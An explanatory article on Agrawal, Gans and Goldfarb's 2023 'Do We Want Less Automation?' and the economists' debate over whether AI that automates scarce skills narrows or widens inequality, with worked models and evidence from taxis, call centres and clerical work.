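# "Do We Want Less Automation?": Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's 2023 Science article and the debate over steering AI

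## What did the article argue, and whom was it answering?

In 2023, University of Toronto economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb published "Do We Want Less Automation?", a short article on artificial intelligence and jobs, in *Science*. They argued that when a machine takes over a task that needs a special skill, people without that skill can become more productive and enter jobs that were closed to them. Automation could then narrow income gaps and raise output. They concluded that, if so, "we may want more automation, not less," a line quoted in University of Toronto Magazine.

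Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) gave the reasoning at greater length in a companion paper, *The Turing Transformation*. Brookings, the Washington think tank, commissioned it and published it as a policy brief in June 2023, and the National Bureau of Economic Research reissued it that October. In it they call the *Science* article "a related argument", so the two may not match point for point. The claims credited to the article below are those reported in the university's own magazine and in Time, which interviewed Gans about it. The rest of the reasoning comes from the companion paper.

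A job is a bundle of tasks, or units of work, some for people and some for machines. Writing to clients, for instance, is one task in an estate agent's job. Automation means having a machine do a task that people did before, as when ChatGPT writes a letter, the example Gans gave in the interview. Augmentation means using technology to make people more capable or productive, often by letting them do what they could not do before. An agent who writes badly, for example, can now send a good letter. The same software automates the letter and augments the agent, which is why "Do We Want Less Automation?", as quoted in Time, calls automation and augmentation "not polar opposites". The skill premium is the extra pay workers earn for a scarce skill, such as fluent writing in an office where few people write well.

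### The case against imitating people

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb name three opponents in the companion paper. One is the journalist John Markoff, whose 2016 book *Machines of Loving Grace* praised engineers who built tools for people over those who tried to replace people. The other two are the economists Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who supplied most of the economic argument.

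In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by asking whether its answers could pass for a person's. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, objects that achieving this old ambition of computer science would weaken workers' bargaining power. When the knowledge a firm needs is in a worker's head, the firm has to keep paying that worker and listening to them. Once engineers have put the same ability into software, the firm can own it and copy it. The worker becomes easier to replace, and loses pay and a voice in decisions. Brynjolfsson grants that a fully automated economy could still share its income widely, but people whose work nobody needed would be badly placed to protest if those in control of the machines stopped sharing. He uses the term "Turing Trap" for the danger that human-like AI will replace workers, concentrate wealth and power, and leave those who lose out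 with no way to improve their position.

Brynjolfsson blames the incentives of three groups for pushing the market toward automation. Researchers like to copy human abilities because humans prove that the task can be done, which makes it a safe student project. Managers find it simplest to swap a machine into one task at a time, and wages are the biggest item in almost every company's budget. Legislators tax labor more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson imagines two ventures that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. The second generates far less tax in total because it pays no wages to tax. Firms' accounts also leave out the harm that lost work does to families and towns.

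He also thinks that imitating human work offers smaller gains than creating new goods and services. If an inventor had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pottery, but nothing like modern health or living standards. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, and 60 percent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

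Acemoglu had made a similar argument a year earlier in *Redesigning AI*, the lead essay in a spring 2021 *Boston Review* forum to which Brynjolfsson contributed a response. *The AI road not taken*, an excerpt from the essay, takes schools as its first example. Developers were automating grading and replacing core lessons with online material, Acemoglu wrote, but AI could instead help teachers adapt the material to each student in real time. This would create new teaching tasks and raise demand for teachers. He saw a similar missed chance in health care, where few people had tried to use AI to help nurses, technicians and doctors offer patients new services.

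Acemoglu's reasons for distrusting the market only partly overlap with Brynjolfsson's. When a company invents something that creates new tasks, much of the benefit goes to workers whose wages rise and to firms that later find uses for it. Inventors don't take those gains into account, so they produce too few such inventions. Researchers also crowd into whichever approach is ahead, even where another would be more productive, and they shape each other's sense of what is exciting. Nor did Acemoglu think the market's record justified trusting it. Total factor productivity, the measure of how much more an economy gets from the same labor and capital, grew by almost 2 percent a year in the United States between 1920 and 1970, but by little more than 0.5 percent a year over the three decades before he wrote.

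US taxes add to the incentive to automate. Acemoglu (2021), in *The Post-COVID World, Inequality and Automation*, put the effective tax on labor at more than 25 percent over the past 40 years. The rate on equipment and software had fallen from about 15 percent roughly two decades earlier to under 5 percent in many cases. If a worker and a machine cost the same before tax and did the job equally well, a firm would therefore choose the machine.

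Acemoglu and Brynjolfsson both wanted to redirect the technology, not stop it. Acemoglu asked governments to use tax reform and research subsidies to steer innovation toward tools that raise the demand for labor. Brynjolfsson wanted to remove the excess incentives for automation and to replace the Turing Test with benchmarks for systems that achieve what no human could alone.

### Whose skill does the machine replace?

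Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb dispute one step in this argument, the link between what engineers set out to build and what then happens to workers. If that link is weak, changing engineers' goals will not reliably protect workers.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's own argument starts from differences in skill among workers. Many jobs combine a task that few people can do with others that many people can do, and the hard task keeps most people out of the job. Suppose a machine can do the hard task. It substitutes for the few workers who had mastered that task, and their skill premium shrinks. But it complements everyone who can do only the remaining tasks, making their abilities worth more because they can now take the job. An engineer would call the machine pure automation, yet most of the workers it affects would experience it as augmentation. The effect on inequality therefore depends on whose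 tasks the machine does. Agrawal and colleagues use the term "Turing Transformation" for the favorable case, in which automating a scarce skill opens jobs to workers who lack it. They support the argument with a small formal model, in which the opposite outcome is also possible.

The article's argument depends largely on whether AI copies scarce, well-paid skills. Brynjolfsson feared that human-like AI would replace many ordinary workers and enrich a few stars, while Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb expected it to copy the stars' skills. They cite a 2019 study by the economist Michael Webb, who found that common verbs in machine learning patents, such as "recognize", "predict" and "detect", are also common in the tasks of relatively high-wage workers. The study is evidence of what inventors aim to do, and the three economists say it leaves open whether lower-paid workers gain.

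Medicine is their clearest case. Doctors spend much of their training learning to diagnose, and diagnosis is perhaps the main skill that sets them apart from other medical staff. In 2021 the United States had 760,000 jobs for physicians and surgeons, with median pay above $200,000, and about 3 million for registered nurses. Software that diagnoses would probably hurt many doctors. But nurses, pharmacists and paramedics, many of them good at daily care or at helping frightened patients, could take on more of the work and perhaps earn more. According to University of Toronto Magazine, the *Science* article also discusses physicians. Goldfarb suggested to the magazine that nurse practitioners or pharmacists could use such tools for simpler conditions.

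The gain depends on someone letting the nurse act on the machine's diagnosis. Still, the example shows how close the two camps can be. Acemoglu also wanted AI that would let nurses do more, which he classed as augmentation. Agrawal and colleagues arrive at much the same result by automating what the doctor does.

The companion paper also describes a British landscaper with poor literacy, whose mentor wrote about him on Twitter in December 2022. The mentor used OpenAI's software to turn the landscaper's draft to a client, "Sally I am starts work at yours monday from dave", into a polite, correctly punctuated email. Poor writing had kept the landscaper from customers who would have paid for his gardening, and software that writes as well as an educated person removed that obstacle.

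Gans told a version of the story to Time, with an immigrant gardener who speaks little English, after the interviewer asked whether AI might reduce inequality only by dragging experts down. He conceded that gardeners who are native speakers would earn somewhat less, but he expected many others to earn a lot more and thought most skilled people had other abilities to fall back on. He concluded only that it is "not obvious" that AI will create massive new inequality. An email and a hypothetical nurse can't establish more than that, but the authors also point to ride-hailing drivers and call-center agents, for whom there are data.

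### Computers and the internet

Agrawal and colleagues also argue that augmentation can hurt less-skilled workers, just as automation can help them, and they offer two large historical examples of such harm. Neither magazine account attributes this part of the argument to the *Science* article.

The personal computer grew out of the work of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who wanted machines to extend human abilities, and Steve Jobs called computers bicycles for the mind. By Markoff's standard they are augmentation, because they store and transform information in ways no person can. Yet economists who studied American wages found that computers widened inequality. High-paid and low-paid work grew while middle-paid work shrank. Educated workers who were good at solving problems and persuading others benefited more from computers, while bookkeepers, clerks and factory workers with routine tasks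 fared worse. A later study matched companies' software spending to their employees' pay and found that the spending raised the earnings of high-wage workers more than those of low-wage workers.

The internet delivered information and, for the most part, did not take over any particular human task either. Information is worth most to people trained to interpret and act on it, so the best-paid workers and the richest places benefited, and people with less education benefited less.

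Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb add a caveat to both examples. They concede that computers and digital communication, which many people have called "automation", are formally difficult to classify. They decline to take a strong stand on which label fits, and treat the difficulty as part of their point.

This concession costs them something. A computer that displaces a bookkeeper has automated bookkeeping, on anyone's definition, and Acemoglu blames automation for much of the loss of shared growth in the United States. He could claim the same history for his own side. The two examples are therefore weak evidence that augmentation as such widens inequality. They do better against the idea that a technology's designers settle who benefits from it, because Engelbart's intentions did nothing for the clerks. On that narrower matter Brynjolfsson had already given ground. Brynjolfsson wrote that most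 technologies have elements of both and that the outcome depends a great deal on how people deploy them, which was his reason for preferring broad tax incentives to rules about particular inventions. (He also thanked Goldfarb for comments on the essay.)

### Judging AI by its outcomes

In the companion paper, Agrawal and colleagues conclude that researchers and policymakers should judge AI by its outcomes for workers rather than by whether it imitates people. They call human-centered research a "laudable goal" but object to treating it as the only route to good jobs. They suggest that engineers also look for the skills that bring outsized incomes and build machines that let many more people benefit from those skills. This proposal starts from the distribution of pay, whereas Brynjolfsson's starts from the limits of human ability.

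Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb asked little of government. Their *Science* article accepts that AI will need guardrails, for instance in health care and privacy, according to University of Toronto Magazine. Goldfarb told the magazine that he hesitated to recommend policies to speed up adoption, because he saw no clear market failure holding it back, and that he favored rules that clarify responsibilities without slowing the technology. Gans went further in an interview with the International Monetary Fund's magazine (Henriquez 2023, *Embracing Artificial Intelligence*). He said that "letting it rip" was the right policy for the moment, because nobody could learn what the harms were until people used the tools. He wanted governments to monitor for those harms and experiment with remedies.

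The disagreement was about facts as well as labels. Acemoglu and his MIT colleague Simon Johnson had warned in their book *Power and Progress* that companies would use AI for "so-so automation", which displaces workers while barely raising productivity, as clumsy self-checkout kiosks do. Gans, in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, replied that adopting AI is so disruptive that firms do it only when the gain is large, and he cited programmers whose productivity had risen by as much as 50 percent. He also saw no evidence that firms were being short-sighted about what their workers contribute. But he agreed with the book that the direction of technology is a choice, and he still worried that power was too unevenly spread for people to choose well.

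The reply to Brynjolfsson is incomplete on power. The Turing Transformation explains how pay might shift from scarce experts to other workers, but not why the owners of the software would leave the gains with either group. Agrawal and colleagues say that this is an open question, because owners with enough market power could capture the value and leave even the most likely winners no better off. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) were more guarded about the whole prospect. In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, they compared AI to an island of millions of geniuses who work without pause for modest wages, and wrote that their arrival could bring abundant prosperity or profound instability, depending at least in part on what everyone else chooses to do.

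## When does automating a skilled task help less-skilled workers?

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb address this question with a small model of two tasks and two kinds of worker. They adapted it from Acemoglu's 2021 paper *Harms of AI*, in which every worker has the scarce skill, by adding a large group of workers who lack it. Automation that lowers pay in Acemoglu's version can then raise pay for most workers.

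### Two tasks and two kinds of worker

In Agrawal and colleagues' version, a firm needs one unit of each of two tasks for every unit it sells. Output is min{y1, y2}, the smaller of the amounts of task 1 and task 2, so any excess of one task is wasted. In their medical example, task 1 is diagnosis and task 2 is the rest of patient care.

The model has α workers in total for each skilled worker, and α must be above 2. If α is 3, there are two "generic" workers for every skilled one. Everyone has two hours to work and can do one unit of task 2 in an hour. A skilled worker can instead use an hour to do one unit of task 1, but a generic worker does so little of task 1 in an hour that no firm would pay for the time. Outside the sector, anyone can earn w an hour from self-employment, measured in units of the sector's product. If w is 0.3, two hours of self-employment earn 0.6.

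Before AI, firms hire only skilled workers. A skilled worker who spends an hour on each task makes 1 unit and could earn 0.6 elsewhere, which leaves 0.4 for the worker and the firm to bargain over. The worker's pay therefore lies between 0.6 and 1. A firm could instead put a skilled worker on task 1 for both hours and a generic worker on task 2. But splitting the tasks reduces output by a fraction β, because a person learns from doing both tasks or because two people have to coordinate. If β is 0.4, the pair makes 1.2 units instead of 2. The two could earn exactly 1.2 elsewhere, so the firm gains nothing. In general, firms prefer the lone skilled worker when 2β is greater than 1 − 2w, where w is the hourly wage a worker could earn elsewhere. Agrawal and colleagues assume throughout that this condition holds.

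Now an AI system can do task 1 at a cost of c per unit, say 0.25, so every worker can spend both hours on task 2. Splitting the job between person and machine still loses the fraction β of output, so each worker produces 1.2 units and the firm pays 0.3 for the AI. That leaves 2(1 − β)(1 − c), or 0.9, per worker. A firm that can hire people at the outside wage of 0.6 makes money by adopting the AI, and its workers no longer need to be able to do task 1. In general, a firm adopts the AI when (1 − β)(1 − c) exceeds w.

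| Pay for two hours' work | Before AI | With AI, if workers get the gain | With AI, if firms or AI owners keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skilled worker | 0.6 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Each of two generic workers | 0.6 (outside the sector) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| All three together | 1.8 to 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

The middle column shows the Turing Transformation. Generic workers earn 50% more than before, and the skill premium disappears. A skilled worker who used to earn the full 1 now earns 0.9, but one who had bargained badly and earned 0.6 gets the same 50% raise as generic workers.

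If α is 1, there are no generic workers who could enter the job. Adopting the AI then cuts the total from 1 to 0.9, because splitting the tasks wastes more than the machine saves. Agrawal and colleagues identify this case, which is Acemoglu's, with the Turing Trap. Pay might fall even if firms don't adopt the AI. A firm that could hire a worker at 0.6 to work beside the machine would keep 0.3, so it would refuse to pay a skilled worker more than 0.7 to do the job the old way. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this threat too.

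The two camps' models therefore differ mainly in how many people are shut out because they lack the scarce skill. With these numbers, workers' combined income exceeds its pre-AI peak when there is more than one generic worker for every three skilled ones. Nursing and medicine would easily exceed that ratio. But the calculation depends on several assumptions, some of which matter more than the number of generic workers.

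### Who keeps the gain

Agrawal and colleagues do not model bargaining, explaining in a footnote that it would complicate the analysis and add little insight. They note only that pay before AI lies between 2w and 1. After AI, they assume workers receive the whole gain, reasoning that all workers are now in demand and therefore scarce.

That is a strong assumption for a model about inequality. If firms can hire as many people as they want at the outside wage, everyone earns 0.6 and the total is 1.8. If skilled workers earned the full 1 before AI, the total was 2.2, so workers as a group are now worse off. For the total to exceed 2.2, average pay with AI has to rise above about 0.73, so workers must receive more than four-ninths of what the AI adds to their outside earnings.

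The seller of the AI could also take the gain. The model takes the cost c as given, but a seller with no competitors could raise its price from 0.25 to nearly 0.5 before firms stopped wanting to hire generic workers to use its system. That seller would get almost all of the 0.3 that each worker would otherwise have gained. The same AI doing the same task can therefore produce the results in either the middle or the right-hand column of the table, depending on competition among AI sellers and among employers.

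### A mistake in the adoption test

The model also seems to contain a slip. To decide whether AI raises the total surplus, Agrawal and colleagues compare the surplus with AI to a pre-AI surplus of 1 − 2αw, a term that also appears in their earlier Brookings version. This term subtracts the outside wage of all α workers, although firms had hired only the skilled ones. With α at 3, it comes to −0.8, which would mean that the sector was not worth operating even before AI.

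If we subtract only the cost of the workers whom firms actually hired, the surplus without AI is 1 − 2w, or 0.4. With AI it is 2.7 − 1.8, or 0.9, so AI still adds 0.5. Under the corrected test, AI raises the surplus when 2α(1 − β)(1 − c) exceeds 1 + 2(α − 1)w. The last term is what generic workers were already earning elsewhere. The worked example passes, since 2.7 exceeds 2.2.

The correction matters when AI is less efficient. If it costs 0.42 a unit instead of 0.25, each worker yields about 0.7 and the total is about 2.1. That passes the published test, which requires only a total above 1, and firms paying the outside wage would still profit. But the economy would have produced 2.2 without the AI. This is close to the "so-so automation" that Acemoglu and Johnson warned about, and it can happen even with plenty of generic workers.

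The loss occurs because, in the model, the whole sector switches to the new method, including people who were better at the old one. In the main example, a skilled worker can still make 1 unit alone, but makes only 0.9 with the AI. If skilled workers kept working alone and only generic workers used the AI, total output would be 2.8 units instead of 2.7. Firms competing for staff would then have no reason to cut a skilled worker's pay below 1, as long as the product sold for the same price.

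### Prices and the remaining task

The worked example keeps the price fixed while the sector's output rises from 1 unit to 3.6, but customers would probably buy that much only at a lower price. If the price fell by a third relative to other prices, the 0.9 units that each AI-assisted worker yields would be worth only 0.6, no more than self-employment pays. A skilled worker working alone would earn at most 0.67. The gap between the two would nearly close, but only because the skilled worker earned less. Generic workers would gain only by paying less for the product.

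How far the price falls depends on how much more people buy when something gets cheaper. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten and customers want no more calculators than before, the firm needs only one worker. If lower prices bring in enough new customers, it hires more workers. Generic workers therefore do best where many people go without a service because of its price, as may be the case in health care or translation, and worst where customers already have about as much as they want.

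People must also remain better value than machines at task 2. Suppose the AI learned to do task 2 as well, again for 0.25 a unit. A firm could then get the 1.2 units a worker contributes in two hours from the AI for 0.3, half of what the worker can earn outside. Firms would stop hiring, and everyone would go back to earning 0.6, if self-employment still paid that much. Agrawal and colleagues use taxis as an example, with navigation as task 1 and driving as task 2. Phone maps opened the trade to anyone who could drive, but self-driving cars would close it to them again.

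Imas's newsletter also explains why a firm might be especially keen to take that second step. Automating a task has a fixed cost, such as buying software and connecting it to the firm's other systems. If the worker has nineteen other tasks, the firm pays that cost and still needs the worker. If only one task is left, automating it saves the firm the whole wage. So when AI reduces a job to one common skill, the job becomes easy to enter, but firms also have more reason to automate what remains.

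### Acemoglu's objection

Acemoglu (2025) shows theoretically in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (first circulated in 2024) that inequality may rise even when AI makes low-skill workers more productive in certain tasks, if the technology doesn't also create new tasks for them. This seems to contradict Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb.

A variation on the two-task model shows one way this can happen. Suppose there are equal numbers of skilled and generic workers, splitting the tasks costs nothing, and each pair makes 2 units and shares them equally, so each person earns 1. Then a tool doubles what generic workers can do in an hour of task 2 but doesn't affect task 1. Output can't rise, because the skilled workers are already doing all the task 1 they can, so firms now need only half as many generic workers. Generic workers compete for the remaining jobs, and their pay falls 40 percent, to the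 outside wage of 0.6, even though they are twice as productive. Each skilled worker can then claim up to 1.7.

This limits the Toronto argument but doesn't refute it. A tool that only makes low-skill workers better at certain tasks may leave fewer jobs for them, whereas the Turing Transformation opens more jobs to them. Many tools could have either effect. Software that drafts replies might let people with weak writing skills apply for office jobs, or it might let existing junior staff answer twice as many letters, so the office needs fewer of them. A finding that AI helps the least productive workers most doesn't show which effect is occurring.

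Acemoglu also made forecasts from estimates of which tasks AI could affect. He expected AI to raise inequality less than earlier automation because its effects were spread more evenly across demographic groups. But he found no evidence that it would reduce inequality in pay, and he predicted a wider gap between capital and labor income. These forecasts depend on what AI could do when he wrote, so they will become outdated sooner than the theoretical result.

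### When one task affects the value of another

In the two-task model, every hour of work is equally good. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) dropped that assumption in *O-Ring Automation*. They built on the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 theory that one badly done task can ruin a whole product, which is named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among tasks, and the quality of the job's output is found by multiplying the qualities of those tasks.

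Suppose a worker has ten hours and two tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the two qualities. Spending five hours on each task gives an output of 5 × 5, or 25. If a machine takes over one task at a quality of only 3, the worker can spend all ten hours on the other, and output rises to 10 × 3, or 30, even though the machine does its task worse than the worker did. Output would rise with any machine quality above 2.5, leaving aside the machine's cost. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism, and it means labor income can rise when firms automate part of a job.

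By the same arithmetic, using machines of quality 3 for both tasks would give only 9, so the firm has good reason to keep the worker. That reason disappears as machine quality approaches 10, and the firm could switch sooner to save the wage. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans warns that the effect on wages is harder to predict once full automation becomes credible, because the worker may be more valuable than ever but the firm also has a better alternative to employing them.

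The focus mechanism mostly helps people who already have the job. Gans gives the examples of a lawyer freed from document review and a radiologist freed from routine triage, both experts who can then spend more time on the hardest part of their work. If AI takes over the easy tasks and leaves the expert ones, it may raise the skill premium without helping anyone outside the profession.

Gans therefore draws on work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who distinguish between automating the more expert and the less expert parts of an occupation. When software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder, fewer people qualify, and wages can rise as employment falls. When it takes over the most demanding part, more people can do the job, and employment may rise as wages fall. The worked example follows the second pattern. Employment in the sector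 triples while pay in it falls from as much as 1 to 0.9. Looking only at average pay in the occupation would show a loss, even though two of every three workers received a large raise.

Firms can also redesign jobs in ways that exclude less-skilled workers. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that automation can preserve a top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to include the automated task. For example, a hospital with diagnostic software could keep its doctors and ask them to handle more patients instead of giving nurses more authority.

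### Productivity and inequality can move separately

The two-task model also assumes that everyone is equally good at task 2, which favors its conclusion. *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, a theoretical paper on how to interpret trials of such tools, lets workers differ in their skill at every task and choose which tasks to do themselves and which to delegate. The effect on inequality depends on whether people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others, and on how their skills compare with the machine's. If the best diagnosticians are also the best at caring for patients, automating diagnosis leaves them ahead. But if the best carers are poor diagnosticians, a mediocre machine may help them catch up, and a better one may put them ahead of the best diagnosticians. Inequality can therefore fall and then rise as the technology improves, so even if a trial finds that this year's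 tool reduces inequality, next year's may increase it.

In a later paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb modeled people who use cognitive tools to improve a task step by step. They concluded that AI can raise or lower inequality, depending on the context.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, left automation out of the theory because growing evidence suggested that people use current AI more often as a tool than as a replacement. In the first of their two models, using AI takes its own expertise. When more people have that expertise, AI raises productivity more and harms wage equality less.

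In Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's second model, AI changes which tasks people can do with their existing skills, and workers move toward the tasks that pay best. Productivity is especially sensitive to tasks that very few people can do, because those tasks limit overall output. Inequality depends more on how many workers compete for a narrow set of tasks and push down one another's pay. Imagine a clinic with too few people who can read scans and far too many applicants for reception work. A tool that lets a few receptionists read scans could greatly increase the number of patients treated, but receptionists' pay would barely change if most applicants still had no other work available. For less-skilled workers to gain as a group, the tool has to open the scarce task to many of them, and the researchers conclude that education and training help to determine how many can take it up.

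## Has AI raised less-skilled workers so far?

AI tools have opened some work to people without scarce skills and have helped weaker workers catch up in output. There is less evidence that the tools raised those workers' pay. The longest record comes from ride-hailing, which both sides of the debate cite.

### What happened to taxi drivers

Since 1865, London taxi drivers have had to pass "the Knowledge", a test on the city's streets. Most study for three or four years. A phone now gives the same routes for free, and apps such as Uber find the passengers, so almost anyone with a car can do the work.

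Agrawal and colleagues rely on American evidence for the drivers' losses. In *Drivers of disruption*, Berger, Chen and Frey (2018) compared US metropolitan areas that Uber entered at different times. Incumbent taxi drivers' earnings fell by about 10 percent relative to places without Uber, with no significant change in how much they worked. In an earlier version of the study, described by the Oxford Martin School (2017), the number of self-employed drivers in a city rose by almost 50 percent on average after Uber arrived. These findings roughly match the Toronto argument, which predicts a modest loss for incumbents and opportunities for many others.

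But the 10 percent figure describes salaried drivers, who were a minority. In *Driving the Gig Economy*, Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2024) point out that the taxi and limousine industry had about 42,000 salaried drivers and 163,000 self-employed ones in 2010. The researchers used tax records to follow self-employed people who were driving before Uber came. In cities that did not cap the number of taxis, drivers who had made at least $12,000 in 2010 were earning about $1,200 a year less four years after Uber's arrival than they otherwise would have, a loss of almost 7 percent of their 2010 earnings. Drivers who had made less than $12,000 lost a little over $600 a year and became more likely to quit the industry.

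The newcomers' gains were often small. The number of self-employed drivers more than tripled between 2013 and 2016, but the average person who started in 2016 earned only $2,110 that year after expenses, compared with $7,190 for those who started in 2011. Three-quarters of the 2016 entrants also had a wage job during the year, so for many of them driving supplemented a paycheck. Driving was also a fallback, since people who had lost jobs in large layoffs became much more likely to take it up once Uber operated in their area.

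It's also hard to say how much of this the navigation software caused. Drivers could get phone maps in every city, but the results differed with local rules. New York required ride-hailing drivers to take a 24-hour course, pass an exam and license their cars as commercial vehicles. Uber's arrival increased entry less there than elsewhere, and incumbents' earnings rose slightly. Uber also matched drivers with passengers and, in many cities, gave people a way around the cap on taxis. A nurse with diagnostic software would have a machine to do the hard task, but not these other two advantages unless the rules changed too.

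Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, accept most of this history but do not consider ride-hailing pro-worker. They reserve that term for technology that makes human expertise more valuable, and ride-hailing made drivers' expertise less valuable. They acknowledge that it created substantial opportunities and that the entrants now vastly outnumber the incumbents, and they take the rush of entrants as a sign that people preferred the work to their alternatives.

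Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb write that US taxi and chauffeur employment grew by around 60 percent between 2000 and 2018, but the counts in their endnote, 288,971 and 780,371, imply growth of about 170 percent. Even the larger figure may be too low, because it comes from a household survey, and Abraham and colleagues found that this survey captured little of the growth in self-employed driving that appears in tax records.

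Drivers' average annual income fell over the same period from 67 to 55 percent of the economy-wide average. Some of that fall may be due to newcomers who drove only a few hours a week. If a full-time driver earns $30,000 and a student joins who earns $5,000 on weekends, average income drops to $17,500 although nobody has taken a pay cut. The average therefore doesn't show whether less-skilled workers gained. That would require knowing what the newcomers would have earned without the app.

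Driverless taxis now threaten the jobs of both established drivers and newcomers. Companies such as Waymo and Zoox are introducing them across US metropolitan areas, and Acemoglu and colleagues write that for ride-hailing drivers the technology "could mean the end of the road." These cars automate driving, which people still had to do when they used phone maps. Someone who began driving for Uber in 2015 may lose that job before reaching retirement.

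### Higher productivity and higher pay

In *Generative AI at Work*, a 2023 working paper, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied call-center agents who help customers with software problems, in calls averaging more than half an hour. An AI system suggested what to say in real time, and agents could use or ignore its suggestions.

The newest and least productive agents improved substantially, while the most productive gained little or nothing. There was also some evidence that weaker agents were learning what their stronger colleagues would have said. Agrawal and colleagues count this as a Turing Transformation, in which the AI takes over the scarcer skill of finding the right answer and leaves the agent to explain it politely.

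Noy and Zhang found a similar pattern in writing. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), they studied 453 marketers and grant writers and gave some of them, chosen at random, access to ChatGPT. Those with access wrote faster and better and enjoyed the work more, and the less-skilled writers benefited most. Because access was random, the tool probably caused the difference.

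These results are about output, and higher output need not lead to higher pay. Suppose a call center has ten experts who each resolve three problems an hour and ten novices who each resolve two, for a total of 50. An AI assistant then raises the novices to 2.8 and does nothing for the experts. This narrows the productivity gap between novices and experts from a third to 7 percent. But if customers still bring 50 problems an hour, the center needs only eight novices. Two lose their jobs, and the other eight have no obvious leverage to ask for a raise.

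Cheaper support might instead bring in enough customers to keep all ten. Even then, the agents in the study already had the job, while the Toronto argument is mainly about people who could not get one.

Pay records also miss some of AI's effects on workers. Gans gives the example of a software engineer who uses AI to get through documentation and routine debugging, then spends the time saved on a tool they enjoy building. Payroll records would show little change, even though the job has changed a lot. AI can also lengthen the working day without changing the recorded hours, so workers can be worse off even when their pay is steady.

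### Which tasks disappear from a job

Research on earlier computers covers a longer period. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) studied what happened in 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018 when jobs lost their harder or easier tasks. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018, using software that matches sentences by meaning, to find which tasks had gone and which were new. They scored how expert each task was by its vocabulary, treating rare words that belong to a particular field, such as engineering or plumbing, as a sign of specialized knowledge.

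Two kinds of clerk show the pattern. Computers took over much of the routine work of both, but left them with very different jobs.

| Occupation | What computers mainly took over | Hourly pay after inflation, 1980 to 2018 | Employment, 1980 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Easier tasks, such as basic bookkeeping | $13.07 to $18.17 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million |
| Inventory clerks | Harder tasks, such as tracking stock and working out prices | $14.30 to $12.43 | 0.54 million to 1.48 million |

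The accounting clerks were left with the harder work, and the inventory clerks mostly with counting and stocking, which almost anyone could do.

The same pattern held across the 303 occupations. Autor and Thompson measured changes in required expertise in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely occupations differ. When an occupation's requirements rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, its wages rose by a little under 2 percent and its employment fell by about 5 percent, relative to other occupations. When requirements fell, relative wages fell and relative employment rose.

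This supports one part of the Toronto argument, since removing expert tasks did tend to open occupations to more people. It is less clear whether the people who came in were better off. Autor and Thompson could not reliably separate a fall in incumbents' pay from the arrival of less expert workers who earned less to begin with. An inventory clerk on $12.43 may have come from a job that paid $10 or from one that paid $15. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge another possible explanation for the accounting clerks, that firms may have needed fewer of them once each could do more.

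The employment result is weaker in a stricter test. To get closer to cause and effect, Autor and Thompson used the routine tasks each occupation contained at the start to predict how it would change. Wages moved as they expected, but employment did so only when they left out four occupations in which it had collapsed: telephone operators, lathe operators and two groups of textile and office machine operators. They attribute the collapse almost entirely to automation and international trade.

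These four occupations matter for AI, even though there is a statistical case for dropping outliers. The theory assumes that every occupation keeps some simple tasks that machines can't do, so newcomers can still enter it when the expert tasks are automated. Autor and Thompson say the four occupations run counter to this assumption.

Automation can move the same occupation in different directions over time. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson describe how Amazon's inventory systems took most of the thinking out of warehouse work while the company hired enormous numbers of people. Amazon is now trying to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots. The remaining jobs could be more technical and better paid, but there would be fewer of them, and many of the people hired when the work became simpler might not qualify.

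### Jobs and pay since ChatGPT

Early evidence on wages since ChatGPT's launch looks more like the case of the accounting clerks than that of the inventory clerks. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* reports a study of job postings in 39 countries by Klein Teeselink and Carey (2026). In jobs where AI could do the lower-skill tasks, wages were slightly higher over the two and a half years after the launch. That helps people who can do the harder work that remains, but not those who relied on the easier work to get into the job. If employers now want more skill for the higher wage, the job may have become harder to get.

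This matters most for young people, who often start with the simpler tasks of a profession. Many have struggled to find work, but it is hard to tell how much AI has contributed. Autor said in an interview for Issues in Science and Technology's *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?* that "we really don't know" how many jobs have been lost to AI. Employment growth among the young had slowed in every sector, for people with and without college degrees. Employment of software developers, a common example of AI's effects, peaked in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out.

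That timing rules out ChatGPT as the cause of the initial fall, but AI could still be a reason junior hiring stayed weak afterward. To separate AI's effect from that of a general hiring slump, a researcher would have to compare young workers who do tasks that AI can do with similar young workers in the same kinds of firms who don't. A slump should hurt both groups, whereas AI should hurt the first more.

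Autor was less hesitant about a few narrow occupations. Medical transcription (typing up doctors' dictated notes) had "disappeared pretty much", and translation had changed very quickly. He worried that people who lose a specialized job, though they can usually find another, are unlikely to find one that pays as well. He was not worried about a general shortage of jobs.

### A forecast of who gains

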